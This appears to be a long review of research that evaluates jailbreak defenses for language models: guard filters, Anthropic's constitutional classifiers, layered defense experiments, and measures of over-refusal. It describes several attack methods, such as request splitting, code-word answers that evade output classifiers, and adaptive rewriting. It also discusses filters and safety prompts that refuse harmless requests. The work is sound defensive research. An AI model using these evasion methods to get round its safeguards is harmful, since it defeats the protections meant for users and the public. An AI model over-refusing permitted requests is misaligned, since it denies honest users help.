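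Four configurations are on the Pareto front for attack success rate and false positives: both versions of GuardReasoner, Llama Guard on outputs, and the perplexity filter. The last two are there because they block so little, and neither makes Llama-3 noticeably safer. That leaves the two GuardReasoner versions as the serious candidates for an operator who can accept their memory use and delay. They use the most memory of any filter tested and are the two slowest. The paper is inconsistent about which is slower, naming the input version in the text but giving the output version the worst delay score on the leaderboard.

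A small company with one graphics card might reasonably prefer Prompt Guard, but it should first know how many attacks the filter misses, which a single score doesn't show.

### The same guard model before and after the answer

On Llama-3, whether a guard model filtered inputs or outputs hardly affected safety, with scores differing by no more than 1.5 points. False positives differed much more. WildGuard flagged over 10 percent of the OR-Bench prompts as an input filter and under 5 percent as an output filter. Judging from the leaderboard scores, GuardReasoner had a similar gap, with roughly 10 to 12 percent flagged on inputs and 2 to 5 percent on outputs.

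Wang and colleagues attribute the gap to extra context, because their output filters read the request and the answer together. A question about poisons looks less alarming next to an answer about keeping them away from children. Part of the gap could also come from the target model. If Llama-3 wrongly refuses a harmless request, an output filter correctly lets the refusal through, but the user still gets no help.

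On Vicuna, WildGuard and GuardReasoner were about 4 points safer on average when they filtered inputs rather than outputs, though this depended heavily on the attack. LLM-Fuzzer, which varies jailbreak templates written by people, succeeded 4 percent of the time when GuardReasoner filtered inputs and 48 percent when it filtered outputs. DrAttack, which breaks a request into innocent-looking parts, succeeded 15 percent of the time against the input filter and 4 percent against the output filter. WildGuard showed the same pattern. A template is conspicuous in the request, while a request in pieces may look harmful only once the model has answered it. This is the best argument in the benchmark for filtering both inputs and outputs, although doing so creates two chances to block an honest user.

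An output filter is slower than the same model used as an input filter because it has to wait for the target model's answer. An input filter can even save time when it blocks an attack, since the target model never starts writing.

### Filters on both sides of the model

Xin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, argue that testing models without filters exaggerates the danger of jailbreaks, because real services also use filters. They ran ten attacks on five open models and two commercial ones, though not every attack on every model. They then used six filters to check both the attack prompts and the models' answers. Each of their 417 harmful goals has a harmless counterpart on the same topic.

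The researchers found that at least one filter could detect nearly every type of attack. The table shows how the filters handled plain requests, without any jailbreak, and how long each filter took per exchange. InjecGuard is a small classifier similar to Prompt Guard. o3 is a general reasoning model from OpenAI that the researchers simply asked to detect harmful content.

| Filter | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests flagged | Delay |
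|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation service | 77% | 5% | 0.46 s |
| Llama Guard | 96% | 6% | 0.03 s |
| Prompt Guard | 100% | 100% | 0.22 s |
| InjecGuard | 47% | 6% | 0.03 s |
| GradSafe | 97% | 12% | 40.7 s |
| o3 | 99% | 14% | 7.2 s |

Prompt Guard flagged every harmless request in this test, so its success against jailbreaks is not useful evidence here. Its false positive rate was low in the previous benchmark. The results for o3 still support the finding, because it missed at most 9 percent of any attack's prompts and answers. But o3 took seven seconds and cost about one cent per exchange, and it flagged one in seven harmless requests.

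Llama Guard is the better candidate for routine use. On Mistral-7B, where many of the attacks worked best, it missed about 11 percent of attacks on average and 26 percent of those from DrAttack. Like the pass guardrail rate, these figures don't account for the model's own refusals, so fewer attacks would have succeeded than the filter missed.

Many of the false positives are innocent requests that contain an alarming word, such as one for a tutorial on how bomb technology has changed over recent decades. Xin and colleagues conclude that filter developers should now concentrate on reducing false positives, since detection rates are already high. But some of the labels are debatable. One request labeled harmless is for instructions on accessing a cash machine remotely.

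Their own small test of an adaptive attack casts doubt on whether detection is high enough. They ran TAP, which rewrites a request until it works, against Mistral-7B behind OpenAI's moderation service. With no filter, TAP succeeded 97.6 percent of the time. With the filter in place, it succeeded 28.4 percent of the time when it did not account for the filter, and 88.3 percent when it kept rewriting until the answer also passed the filter. The average number of rewriting rounds rose only from 2.0 to 3.4.

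Xin and colleagues read this as evidence that filters make jailbreaking harder. They do, but an extra round or two is little added work for an automated attack. The test covers one attack and one of the weaker filters, so it doesn't show how Llama Guard or o3 would have performed.

### Specialized filters and general models

o3's strong showing fits an earlier result from CeSIA, a French AI safety center. In *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, its researchers present BELLS, a benchmark for filters. They found that commercial and open-source filters did worse than general models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet that they had merely asked to classify a prompt as harmful or benign.

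BELLS has 990 plain prompts, split evenly among harmless, borderline and harmful, and more than 5,000 jailbroken versions. Several specialized filters seemed to react to the form of a jailbreak rather than to what the user wanted. They flagged known jailbreak templates even when the request inside was for a hot chocolate recipe. But Prompt Guard and the open-source filter LLM Guard caught none of the plain requests in some of the most dangerous categories, such as malware and weapons of mass destruction.

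The comparison is a little unfair to Prompt Guard, which is designed to detect attempts at manipulation. A plain request for malware contains no such attempt, and the target model's safety training should handle it. The researchers reply that an operator needs protection against both manipulation and plain harmful requests. That is reasonable if the operator is buying a single filter, but less so if the operator is adding one to a model that already refuses plain requests.

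The BELLS score is

0.25 × detection of jailbroken requests + 0.25 × detection of plain harmful requests + 0.5 × (100 − false positive rate),

with all rates in percent. It gives honest users much more weight than the guardrail leaderboard does. But a filter that flags nothing gets 50 points, and so does a filter that flags everything. The false positive rate also covers only plain harmless prompts, so the score doesn't penalize a filter for blocking the hot chocolate recipe.

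A further experiment helps explain why a filter can be useful even when it runs on the same model it protects. The researchers asked models to classify prompts and, separately, to answer them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's two responses conflicted on about 30 percent of the prompts, and Mistral Large's on more than half. Sometimes a model answered a request it had classified as harmful. A separate check could have stopped those answers without new training, though it would roughly double the amount of computation.

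*The bitter lesson of misuse detection* covers only a handful of specialized filters, and most of its tests date from January and February 2025. It tested Llama Guard only on the plain prompts. The results are a good reason to distrust small pattern-matching filters, but they don't show that training a model to be a filter is a mistake. GuardReasoner, which did best in the guardrail benchmark, is a language model with extra training for the task.

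### Constitutional Classifiers and paid attackers

Anthropic trains its own filters on top of capable models. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes filters meant to stop Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The "constitution" is a written list of allowed and forbidden content. For example, it allows explaining the properties of household chemicals and forbids help with purifying restricted ones. A language model writes allowed and forbidden requests and answers, and the team adds translations, paraphrases and jailbroken versions. They then train one classifier to check requests and another to check answers.

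The output classifier checks the answer as the model writes it. After each token t, it estimates the probability p_t that the complete answer will be harmful, and the system cuts the answer off if this estimate passes a threshold. Because one high estimate is enough to end the answer, training gradually shifts from the current estimate to the highest so far:

p = (1 − ω) × p_t + ω × max(p_1, ..., p_t),

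where ω rises from 0 to 1. The current estimate makes early training stable, and the maximum matches how the filter behaves in use. Users can start reading at once, which removes much of the delay that output filters usually add.

The team offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get detailed answers to all ten of its test questions about such weapons. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 3,000 hours or more. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions, even at half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. Few academic tests involve nearly this much human effort against a single defense.

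However, the filters in that test refused about 44 percent of real traffic on Claude.ai. Sharma and colleagues also describe a more usable version, which raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points (a net 19 refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations) and required 23.7 percent more computation. It cut the success rate of automated jailbreak attempts from 86 percent to under 5 percent. But the paid attackers never tested this version, and its constitution covered only chemical weapons. Similar filters with the broader constitution refused about 1.74 percent of traffic. The paper's best-known safety and refusal figures therefore come from different systems.

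The paper also qualifies the result from BELLS. The trained classifiers, built on the small model Claude 3.5 Haiku, stopped more jailbreaks than the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the team had only prompted to act as a filter. They also refused fewer ordinary requests and cost less. Starting from a capable model seems to matter, and further training for a well-defined task can then improve it.

### A cheaper second generation

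Attackers later found that they could get past this design's input classifier by scattering a harmful request through innocent-looking text, or have the model answer in code words that the output classifier couldn't interpret without seeing the request. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) responded in *Constitutional Classifiers++* with an "exchange classifier" that reads the answer together with the request, much as the output filters in the guardrail benchmark do.

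This was safer but cost 50 percent more to run, so the team moved to checking in two stages. In the final version, a linear probe, a very simple classifier, reads the internal states that the target model computes anyway while writing. If the probe's score is high, as it was for about 5.5 percent of traffic, a larger classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 examines the exchange. The system then combines the two scores:

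z = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier.

The probe can use a low threshold for flagging because a high score only triggers a closer check. The two classifiers also tend to make different mistakes, so combining them works better than combining two ordinary guard models.

| System | Computing cost relative to first row | Serious jailbreaks found | Attack attempts | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
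| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage classifiers | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final version with probe | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

A serious jailbreak here is one that got answers to more than five of eight target questions, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

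The saving in computation is very large and plausible, but the improvement in refusals is smaller than the paper's summary suggests. Cunningham and colleagues compare the final system's refusal rate of 0.05 percent with the 0.38 percent from the first paper. In their own table, however, the older design has a rate of 0.073 percent, so a fair comparison shows a reduction of about a third. The final version also refuses somewhat more than the two systems before it.

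The evidence that the final version is safer than the older design is suggestive at best. At the older design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about 3.7 serious jailbreaks on average, but even at that rate, chance would produce one or none about 12 percent of the time. The protected models and some test questions also changed between rounds. Experts outside the bounty program found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, although they needed automated tools and considerable effort.

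A successful jailbreak may still give the attacker poor answers. Two attacks of the kind that got past the older filters lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a set of difficult science questions from 74 percent to 32 percent with one and 49 percent with the other. An attack success rate doesn't reflect this loss unless the judge also checks whether the answers are correct.

A refusal rate of 0.05 percent means about 500 refusals in a million requests. Some of those will be real attacks, so the number of wrongly refused requests is lower. This rate is not comparable to the 2 to 22 percent that general filters flagged on OR-Bench, because Anthropic's filters cover only a few kinds of weapons, which most users never mention, while OR-Bench consists of prompts chosen to look harmful. The filters burden chemists and biologists more than the average user. Sharma and colleagues report a larger increase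 in refusals for questions about chemistry, and Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than their other classifiers did.

Unlike most outside researchers, a developer can measure refusals on its own traffic and pay people to attack a complete system for weeks. But it also chooses the target questions, the threshold and the definition of a serious jailbreak. Neither paper tests WildGuard or GuardReasoner under the same conditions, and CeSIA couldn't include Anthropic's filters in BELLS because outsiders had no access to them. The two papers are good evidence that Anthropic improved its own filters, especially by reducing the compute they need, but a customer can't use them to judge whether those filters are better than anyone else's.

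### Filters on the newest models

Anthropic now sells the same underlying model with two levels of filtering. Claude Fable is open to everyone and has strong filters for cybersecurity and biology. Claude Mythos has more permissive filters and is open only to approved organizations. The 5.2 versions keep this arrangement (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

Fable's filters cover much more than the weapons filters in the two papers. According to Anthropic's June launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Fable's filters triggered in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average and sometimes caught harmless requests. A session can contain many requests, so this figure isn't comparable with the 0.05 percent above. The system passed flagged requests to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, rather than refusing them outright, so a test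 that counts only refusals could miss the loss of usefulness.

The loss in usefulness is easier to measure when a company sells one model in two forms. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), a software blogger's analysis, reports that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. The two have identical weights, and Anthropic attributes the gap to the cybersecurity filters in a footnote. This is close to an ideal comparison of a system with and without a defense, except that Mythos has some filters too. The test also covers only one kind of work, in which commands can easily resemble hacking, so the result is little guide to how much the filters would affect someone drafting a letter.

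Less public evidence is available on how much safety the filters add. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that after a jailbreak led the US government to impose export controls on the model, Anthropic added a classifier in July that stopped the technique "in over 99% of cases". That rate is high, but it covers one known technique, and attackers can switch to others. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the 5.1 models reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. It also acknowledges that the filters will continue to block some harmless uses, because the company chose a wider safety margin for a model with stronger hacking skills. False positives were nonetheless fewer than at Fable 5's launch.

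Attackers can target the weaker model that takes over flagged requests. According to paddo, every successful attack in Anthropic's own tests of Fable 5.1 ran on that fallback model. An operator who copies this design therefore has to test both models, since an attacker may trigger the filter on purpose.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues that the risk of misuse depends on a developer's safeguards and how it tests them. He proposes legislation that would cover testing and auditing, as well as outside evaluators who work inside AI companies with employee-like access. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators, who could examine its filters in a way that CeSIA could not.

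## A staged experiment on single and combined defenses

A company that rents a model usually can't retrain it, but it can add a safety prompt, a filter on requests, a filter on answers, or all of these. Luo and Han tested 15 such defenses alone and in combination, in an experiment called CASCADE. Their results show what a safety prompt achieves by itself and what it adds to filters.

Luo and Han narrowed the field in four steps.

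1. Compare 19 attacks on undefended models and keep five.
2. Measure how much usefulness each defense or combination costs, and drop the most costly.
3. Run the five attacks against the remaining defenses, one stage at a time. The stages are input filters, changes to the prompt, and output filters.
4. Combine the best options from different stages and test the combinations.

### From 19 attacks to five

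Luo and Han grouped the attacks by type and gave all attacks of the same type an equal number of queries per harmful goal. They used the 100 goals from JailbreakBench and tested six target models, from Vicuna to Claude Sonnet 4.

| Type of attack | Attacks | Queries per goal | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts optimized on open models | 5 | 15 | Adaptive, DSN |
| Instructions about the style of the answer | 3 | 5 | Refusal Suppression |
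| Personas | 3 | 5 | None |
| Disguised requests | 4 | 36 | SequentialBreak |
| Prompts written by another language model | 4 | 80 | ReNeLLM |

Despite its name, the attack called Adaptive is a fixed prompt in this experiment.

Luo and Han gave plain harmful requests the same number of queries as the attacks, and they dropped the persona attacks based on this comparison. On GPT-4o, plain requests succeeded on 7 percent of the goals, while the three persona attacks succeeded on none. Luo and Han think newer models have learned to recognize these well-known personas. They kept two attacks of the first type, Adaptive and DSN, which did well on different models. Adaptive succeeded on every goal against Llama-3 but on only 2 percent against Llama-2, where DSN succeeded on 97 percent.

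HarmBench's judge model scored the answers. Luo and Han compared its scores with their own labels on a sample that included many doubtful cases. The judge agreed with them on 82 percent of answers from undefended models and 90 percent of answers from defended ones. Unequal accuracy can distort the comparison between defended and undefended models, though probably not enough to explain the largest differences below.

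### Usefulness first, then safety

For the second step, Luo and Han measured AlpacaEval win rates on Llama-3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o. Within each stage, they compared single defenses and pairs separately and kept the four in each group whose win rates fell least. This eliminated four of the 15 defenses: SmoothLLM, PAT, OpenAI's moderation service, and a version of the perplexity filter that checks a few words at a time. None of the four was tested against attacks, so the experiment could have missed a defense that was very protective but lowered win rates too much.

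Luo and Han tested 33 configurations of the 11 surviving defenses against the five attacks on Vicuna-7B and GPT-3.5. Two of the filters are new here. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) describes an open-weight model that labels content by reasoning from a written policy. Luo and Han used the 20-billion-parameter version to check requests. To check answers, they used YuFeng-XGuard, a reasoning guard model.

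### Building the Pareto front

A configuration is on the front if it cuts attack success by more than every configuration that loses less usefulness. Eleven of the 33 configurations are on the front.

| Configuration | Checks | ASR reduction | Change in utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard | Requests | 54.0% | −0.8% |
| Llama Guard | Answers | 67.0% | −4.1% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | Requests | 70.1% | −6.7% |
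| WildGuard | Answers | 70.8% | −6.8% |
| Prompt Guard, gpt-oss-safeguard | Requests | 82.3% | −7.0% |
| Llama Guard, WildGuard | Answers | 83.7% | −7.4% |
| Llama Guard, WildGuard, YuFeng-XGuard | Answers | 84.6% | −8.0% |
| Llama Guard, WildGuard, GuardReasoner | Answers | 86.7% | −8.9% |
| All four output filters | Answers | 87.6% | −9.1% |
| Prompt Guard, WildGuard, gpt-oss-safeguard | Requests | 94.2% | −9.9% |
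| The same three and a perplexity filter | Requests | 95.4% | −11.5% |

All 11 configurations on the front are filters, and Prompt Guard used alone dominates each of the eight prompt-based configurations. ICD reduced attack success by 12.1 percent and utility by 1.5 percent, while Self-Reminder reduced them by 18.1 and 6.7 percent. The most protective prompt-based configuration, ICD followed by Self-Reminder, reduced attack success by 30.5 percent and utility by 13.9 percent. RPO's optimized text reduced attack success by only 2.2 percent and utility by 16.3 percent.

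Prompt Guard's 0.7-point advantage over ICD in utility is too small to mean much, but its advantage in safety is large enough to matter. Defensive prompts need no extra memory, and Luo and Han measured responses about half a second faster with Self-Reminder, probably because the answers were shorter. But Prompt Guard is so small that few operators would lack the memory to run it.

### How far the ranking depends on five attacks

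The results behind the averages are very uneven. The table gives the share of goals on which each attack succeeded at least once, averaged over Vicuna and GPT-3.5.

| Attack | No defense | Self-Reminder | Prompt Guard | Prompt Guard, gpt-oss-safeguard on requests | Llama Guard, WildGuard on answers | All four filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 100% | 98% | 0% | 0% | 3.5% | 3% |
| DSN | 93.5% | 31% | 65.5% | 15% | 9% | 0% |
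| Refusal Suppression | 93% | 75.5% | 0% | 0% | 2% | 1.5% |
| SequentialBreak | 100% | 97% | 58% | 20% | 55.5% | 18% |
| ReNeLLM | 93% | 93% | 95% | 49% | 10% | 4% |

Prompt Guard stopped two attacks completely and one not at all. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 22M*, the documentation for a smaller version, says both versions focus on explicit, known attack patterns. That focus fits these results and would also explain why the filter so rarely interferes with honest users' requests.

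The two attacks Prompt Guard stopped account for 40 of the 54 points in its average reduction. On the other three, its average reduction is 23.3 percent and Self-Reminder's is 23.2, so the two are tied on safety. ICD followed by Self-Reminder reaches about 29 percent on those three and would no longer be dominated. Prompt Guard's clear win over all the prompts therefore depends on attackers using patterns it detects.

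Self-Reminder's 18.1-point average depends just as heavily on one result. More than half of it comes from DSN on GPT-3.5, where attack success fell from 94 to 3 percent. On Vicuna, DSN still succeeded on 59 percent of the goals.

Self-Reminder also looks worse when an attack counts as successful if any attempt within the query budget works. In their appendix, Luo and Han also give the average success rate of a single run, in which the attacker tries each variant once. By that measure, Self-Reminder's reduction rises from 18 to 29 percent, and Prompt Guard's only from 54 to 57. Self-Reminder makes many single attempts fail, but a persistent attacker often gets through later. Its reduction is still far smaller than Prompt Guard's by either measure.

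The table also shows why input and output filters work well together. The two input filters let through about half of the ReNeLLM attacks but only a fifth of the SequentialBreak attacks, while the output filters let through more of the SequentialBreak attacks. Together, the input and output filters let through 4 percent of the ReNeLLM attacks and 18 percent of the SequentialBreak attacks.

Prompt Guard blocked every Adaptive prompt by itself, but the table shows 3 percent getting through when three more filters were added. Adding filters shouldn't let more prompts through, so this suggests some error in the figures. Differences of a point or two between strong combinations therefore deserve little trust.

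### Adding a reminder to filters

In the last step, Luo and Han combined stages, and four of their filter combinations appear both with and without Self-Reminder.

| Filters | ASR reduction without reminder | With reminder | Utility without reminder | With reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard, gpt-oss-safeguard on requests | 82.3% | 85.6% | −7.0% | −8.1% |
| Llama Guard, WildGuard on answers | 83.7% | 83.7% | −7.4% | −9.2% |
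| All four of these | 94.6% | 96.7% | −7.8% | −10.2% |
| All four and GuardReasoner on answers | 95.9% | 97.4% | −8.2% | −9.2% |

The reminder lowered utility every time, by 1.0 to 2.4 points, and improved safety by 0 to 3.3 points. An operator who starts with the two input filters gains much more by adding the two output filters than by adding the reminder. The output filters raise safety by 12.3 points and lower utility by 0.8 points, but they need memory for another 15 billion parameters.

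The reminder raises the share of attack success removed by 1.5 points, from 95.9 to 97.4 percent, which cuts the remaining attack success by more than a third, from 4.1 to 2.6 percent. But roughly a third of the gain comes from Adaptive and Refusal Suppression, which Prompt Guard alone had already stopped completely. Results on the other attacks were mixed. SequentialBreak's success fell from 19 to 5 percent on Vicuna and from 15 to 6 percent on GPT-3.5, while ReNeLLM's rose from 1 percent on both models to 5 percent on Vicuna and 7 percent on GPT-3.5.

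Luo and Han warn that changing the input can affect how an output filter behaves. For example, the reminder may have made some harmful answers more hedged and therefore harder for the filters to detect. The experiment can't confirm this, but it would explain why the reminder added nothing on average to Llama Guard and WildGuard.

When the combinations across stages are compared with all the other configurations, they make up the most protective end of the front. Every configuration on the front with a reduction above 84 percent filters both requests and answers, and the two most protective also include Self-Reminder. Self-Reminder is a poor first defense here, but an operator willing to give up usefulness for a little more safety could add it last.

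### The recommended combinations on newer models

Luo and Han recommend three systems for different needs.

- For security, all five filters and Self-Reminder. The filters have 43 billion parameters in total, more than five times as many as the Llama-3 model that Luo and Han used to measure delay, and the system added 2.2 seconds per response.
- For usefulness, Prompt Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard on requests with Llama Guard and WildGuard on answers. This added about half a second.
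- For limited memory, Prompt Guard and WildGuard on requests, with 7 billion parameters and no measurable delay.

The pair of defenses for limited memory reduced attack success by 86.7 percent and utility by 9.6 percent in the main test. Three output filters achieved the same safety with a smaller loss of utility, so the pair belongs on the list only because it is small and fast.

Luo and Han then tested all three on two newer models with HarmBench's 200 text goals, few of which overlap with the first set. Here they measured safety and utility on the same model and added the harmless prompts from XSTest.

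| Model and system | ASR reduction | Change in utility | XSTest prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini, security | 100.0% | +1.4% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, usefulness | 92.3% | −1.9% | 8.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, limited memory | 90.4% | −6.3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, security | 96.3% | −0.5% | 8.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, usefulness | 96.1% | −2.5% | 7.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, limited memory | 84.8% | −10.1% | 1.2% |

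The most complete system also preserved utility best, contrary to the main result. Filters can only block, so the higher score on GPT-5.4-mini must come from the reminder or from chance. Luo and Han suggest that the reminder led the model to write clearer answers, which is plausible, but the 1.4 percent change is small enough to be noise. A safer conclusion is that the reminder did no visible harm to ordinary answers on these two models.

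It is less certain that the reminder caused no extra refusals. Luo and Han define the XSTest figure as the share of "rejected" prompts, and it is exactly zero for both undefended models, which could mean that it counts only prompts blocked by a filter. If so, it misses any that the model itself refused because of the reminder.

The figures for the limited-memory pair are also hard to reconcile. The pair rejected only three of the 250 XSTest prompts, but utility fell by 10.1 percent on Gemini. Either the filters blocked far more of AlpacaEval's ordinary instructions than of XSTest's alarming-sounding ones, or a few blocked answers lowered the utility score disproportionately. The number of blocked instructions would show which explanation is right.

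On GPT-5.4-mini, three of the five attacks rarely worked even without a defense. DSN succeeded on only four of the 200 goals, so a single remaining success counts as a 25 percent failure of the defense. This is why the usefulness system and the limited-memory pair look nearly equal, at 92.3 and 90.4 percent. In absolute terms, the usefulness system cut average attack success from 28.1 percent to 0.3 percent. The limited-memory pair cut it only to 4.4 percent, because ReNeLLM still succeeded on 21.5 percent of the goals.

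### Two sets of models

Outside this check, no point on the front describes a real system, because each combines a safety figure from Vicuna and GPT-3.5 with a utility figure from Llama-3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o. Luo and Han chose the older pair for safety because attacks on those models often succeed, which makes differences between defenses easier to measure. In pilot runs, attacks on the strongest commercial models almost never succeeded.

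Measuring safety and usefulness on different models does little harm to a comparison among input filters, since a filter like Prompt Guard classifies a request the same way whichever model receives it. A reminder, however, works only by changing how the target model responds. In the Security Cube experiment, Self-Reminder worked far better on Llama-3 than on a model with weaker safety training. CASCADE measures the reminder's safety benefit on Vicuna, where it tends to be small, and the usefulness lost on models with stronger safety training. The reminder might have scored considerably better on safety if CASCADE had measured both on a single well-trained model.

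CASCADE also leaves out fine-tuning, which Luo and Han consider out of reach for most operators. The front therefore can't show whether a model trained to resist jailbreaks would beat the filters or make them unnecessary.

### Whether the stages add up

Luo and Han chose the best options at each stage before combining them, and they acknowledge that two mediocre defenses might work better together than two good ones. Whether a second defense helps depends on how often it fails on the same attacks as the first. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, write this as

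ASR₁₂ = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of attacks that get past each defense and ρ is the correlation between their failures. If each defense misses 20 percent of the attacks, the two together miss 4 percent when their failures are unrelated and the full 20 percent when they always fail together. The formula assumes that both defenses face the same input. It doesn't hold if one of them changes what the other sees, as a safety prompt can.

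Alotaibi and Ahmed built a stack of seven defenses around the same version of Vicuna and used the same 100 goals. The stack included a safety prompt, a guard model with 8 billion parameters, and two probes of the target model's internal states. Their two attacks adapted to each defense, unlike most of the attacks in CASCADE. The first was a long automated search over wordings. The second used a language model that rewrote its own prompts, and it made about a thirtieth as many attempts.

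| Defense | Success of automated search | Success of rewriting attack | JailbreakBench's harmless prompts refused | OR-Bench prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% | 8% | 16% |
| Safety prompt | 75% | 7% | 39% | 86% |
| Guard model | 3% | 19% | 26% | 35% |
| All seven defenses | 2% | Not tested | 83% | 99.5% |

The safety prompt gave no protection against the search, and the guard model provided nearly all the protection. Adding the other six defenses to the guard model did not measurably improve safety, but it more than tripled refusals of harmless prompts. Similarly, in a smaller test, adding the safety prompt to one of the probes did not lower attack success, which was 76 percent with both and 73 percent with the probe alone.

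The rewriting attack reversed the ranking of the defenses, because it could rephrase a harmful request so that the guard model classified it as harmless. Adding a safety prompt to a guard model might help against such attacks, but Alotaibi and Ahmed didn't test that combination. A prompt that makes Vicuna refuse 86 percent of OR-Bench would also be hard to use in practice.

An operator who added up the defenses' separate results would have overestimated both safety and usefulness. When the seven defenses were tested separately, 60 of the 100 harmless JailbreakBench prompts were refused by at least one of them. The combined stack refused 83, including 23 that no single defense had refused. Based on their separate results, the six defenses other than the guard model should have let through 47 percent of the attacks when combined, but they let through 57 percent.

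Luo and Han tested their final combinations as complete systems, so these errors don't affect their main figures. The problem is in the selection, because they never tested a defense in combination if it had looked poor alone.

### A grid search over prompts and filters

A second design avoids that problem by testing every combination. In *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models*, Abdulkadir (2025) wrote four short safety instructions, two about jailbreaks and two about malware, and turned each on or off. Combining the 16 resulting prompts with three filter settings gave 48 configurations for Mistral-7B. Abdulkadir tested each one on 50 jailbreak prompts, 50 requests for malware and 50 harmless requests.

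The experiment tested every combination of defenses, which makes it easy to isolate the effect of the safety instructions. Without a filter, jailbreaks succeeded 98 percent of the time with no safety instructions and 98 percent on average with them. With the filter on its "mild" setting, both figures were 90 percent. The malware results also barely changed. Abdulkadir concludes that adding safety instructions to filtering gave better results on harmless requests than filtering alone, but the published figures don't support this. On the mild setting, the rate for harmless requests was 22 percent both with no safety instructions and with all four.

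The measurements are too weak for this result to count as evidence against safety prompts. Abdulkadir used the same classifier as both the filter and the judge. On the mild setting, the filter replaced every answer that scored 0.5 or more for harmfulness with a fixed refusal. The classifier then labeled 90 percent of the final exchanges harmful. Unless the threshold for judging was lower, most of these "successful jailbreaks" were refusals that the classifier flagged because the accompanying request was harmful.

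The measure for honest users has a related flaw. A system could improve its score by refusing more harmless requests, because the measure is the share of those requests whose answers the classifier flags. Despite its name, the "strict" setting is the more lenient of the two, since it blocks only above 0.8.

The search method is the more useful part. Abdulkadir gave the same choices to Optuna, a standard program for tuning settings, which tried 24 configurations on ten prompts of each kind. It took roughly an eighth as long as the grid search and found settings about as good as the grid's best. An operator could use such a search to choose prompts and filters together, provided that a separate judge scores the attacks and the objective counts refusals of harmless requests. Ten prompts per test would be too few to tell good combinations apart, so the best candidates would need a much larger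 test.

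## Why some defenses only make a model refuse more

The safety prompt in Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiment made Vicuna refuse 86 percent of OR-Bench's harmless prompts. The safety prompt may have helped the model recognize harm, or only made it more cautious about everything. Long, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Jailbreak Defenses Work and Ensemble?*, tried to tell these effects apart. They call a general rise in refusals a "safety shift" and an improvement in separating harmful requests from harmless ones "harmfulness discrimination."

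### Sliding along a curve or moving to a higher one

A hypothetical model scores each request by how dangerous it seems and refuses any request above a threshold. Harmless requests score 0 on average and harmful ones score 2, and both sets of scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Because the curves overlap, any threshold will make the model refuse some harmless requests and answer some harmful ones.

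| | Threshold | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.5 | 69% | 7% |
| Safety shift | 1.0 | 84% | 16% |
| Second shift of the same size | 0.5 | 93% | 31% |
| Better discrimination (harmful requests average 3) | 1.5 | 93% | 7% |

A detection curve plots the share of harmful requests refused against the share of harmless requests refused at every possible threshold. A safety prompt that adds half a point to every score has the same effect as lowering the threshold by half a point, so it only moves the model along the same curve, as in the first three rows. The last row is on a higher curve, where the model stops as many attacks as in the third row but refuses far fewer honest users.

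Two standard measures, which *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) applies to the question of when models should act, separate the effects:

d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)].

H is the share of harmful requests refused, F is the share of harmless requests refused, and z converts a share into a position on the bell curve. Discrimination, d′, is 2 in the first three rows and 3 in the last. The criterion, c, falls as the model refuses more readily, from 0.5 in the first row to 0 in the second and −0.5 in the third.

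The gap between H and F is a poor substitute for d′. The first shift widens that gap from 62 to 68 points, although the model is no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

Each further shift also blocks more harmless requests for every harmful one it stops. Out of 100 requests of each kind, the first shift stops 15 more harmful requests and blocks 9 more harmless ones, while the second stops only 9 more harmful requests and blocks 15 more harmless ones. This would explain why Self-Reminder did so badly in USEBench on Llama-3, which already resisted nearly all the attacks.

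### How Long and colleagues sorted the defenses

Long and colleagues worked mainly with LLaVA-1.5, an open model that takes images as well as text. They asked it to choose between complying with a request and refusing it, and treated the probability of the "refuse" option as its refusal probability. They asked twice, with the options swapped, and averaged the results. From these probabilities they calculated two measures:

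- Mean shift is the average refusal probability with the defense minus the average without it, calculated separately for harmful and harmless requests.
- Distance change is the increase in the distance between the harmful and harmless distributions of refusal probability. They measured distance with a statistic such as Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when the distributions are identical.

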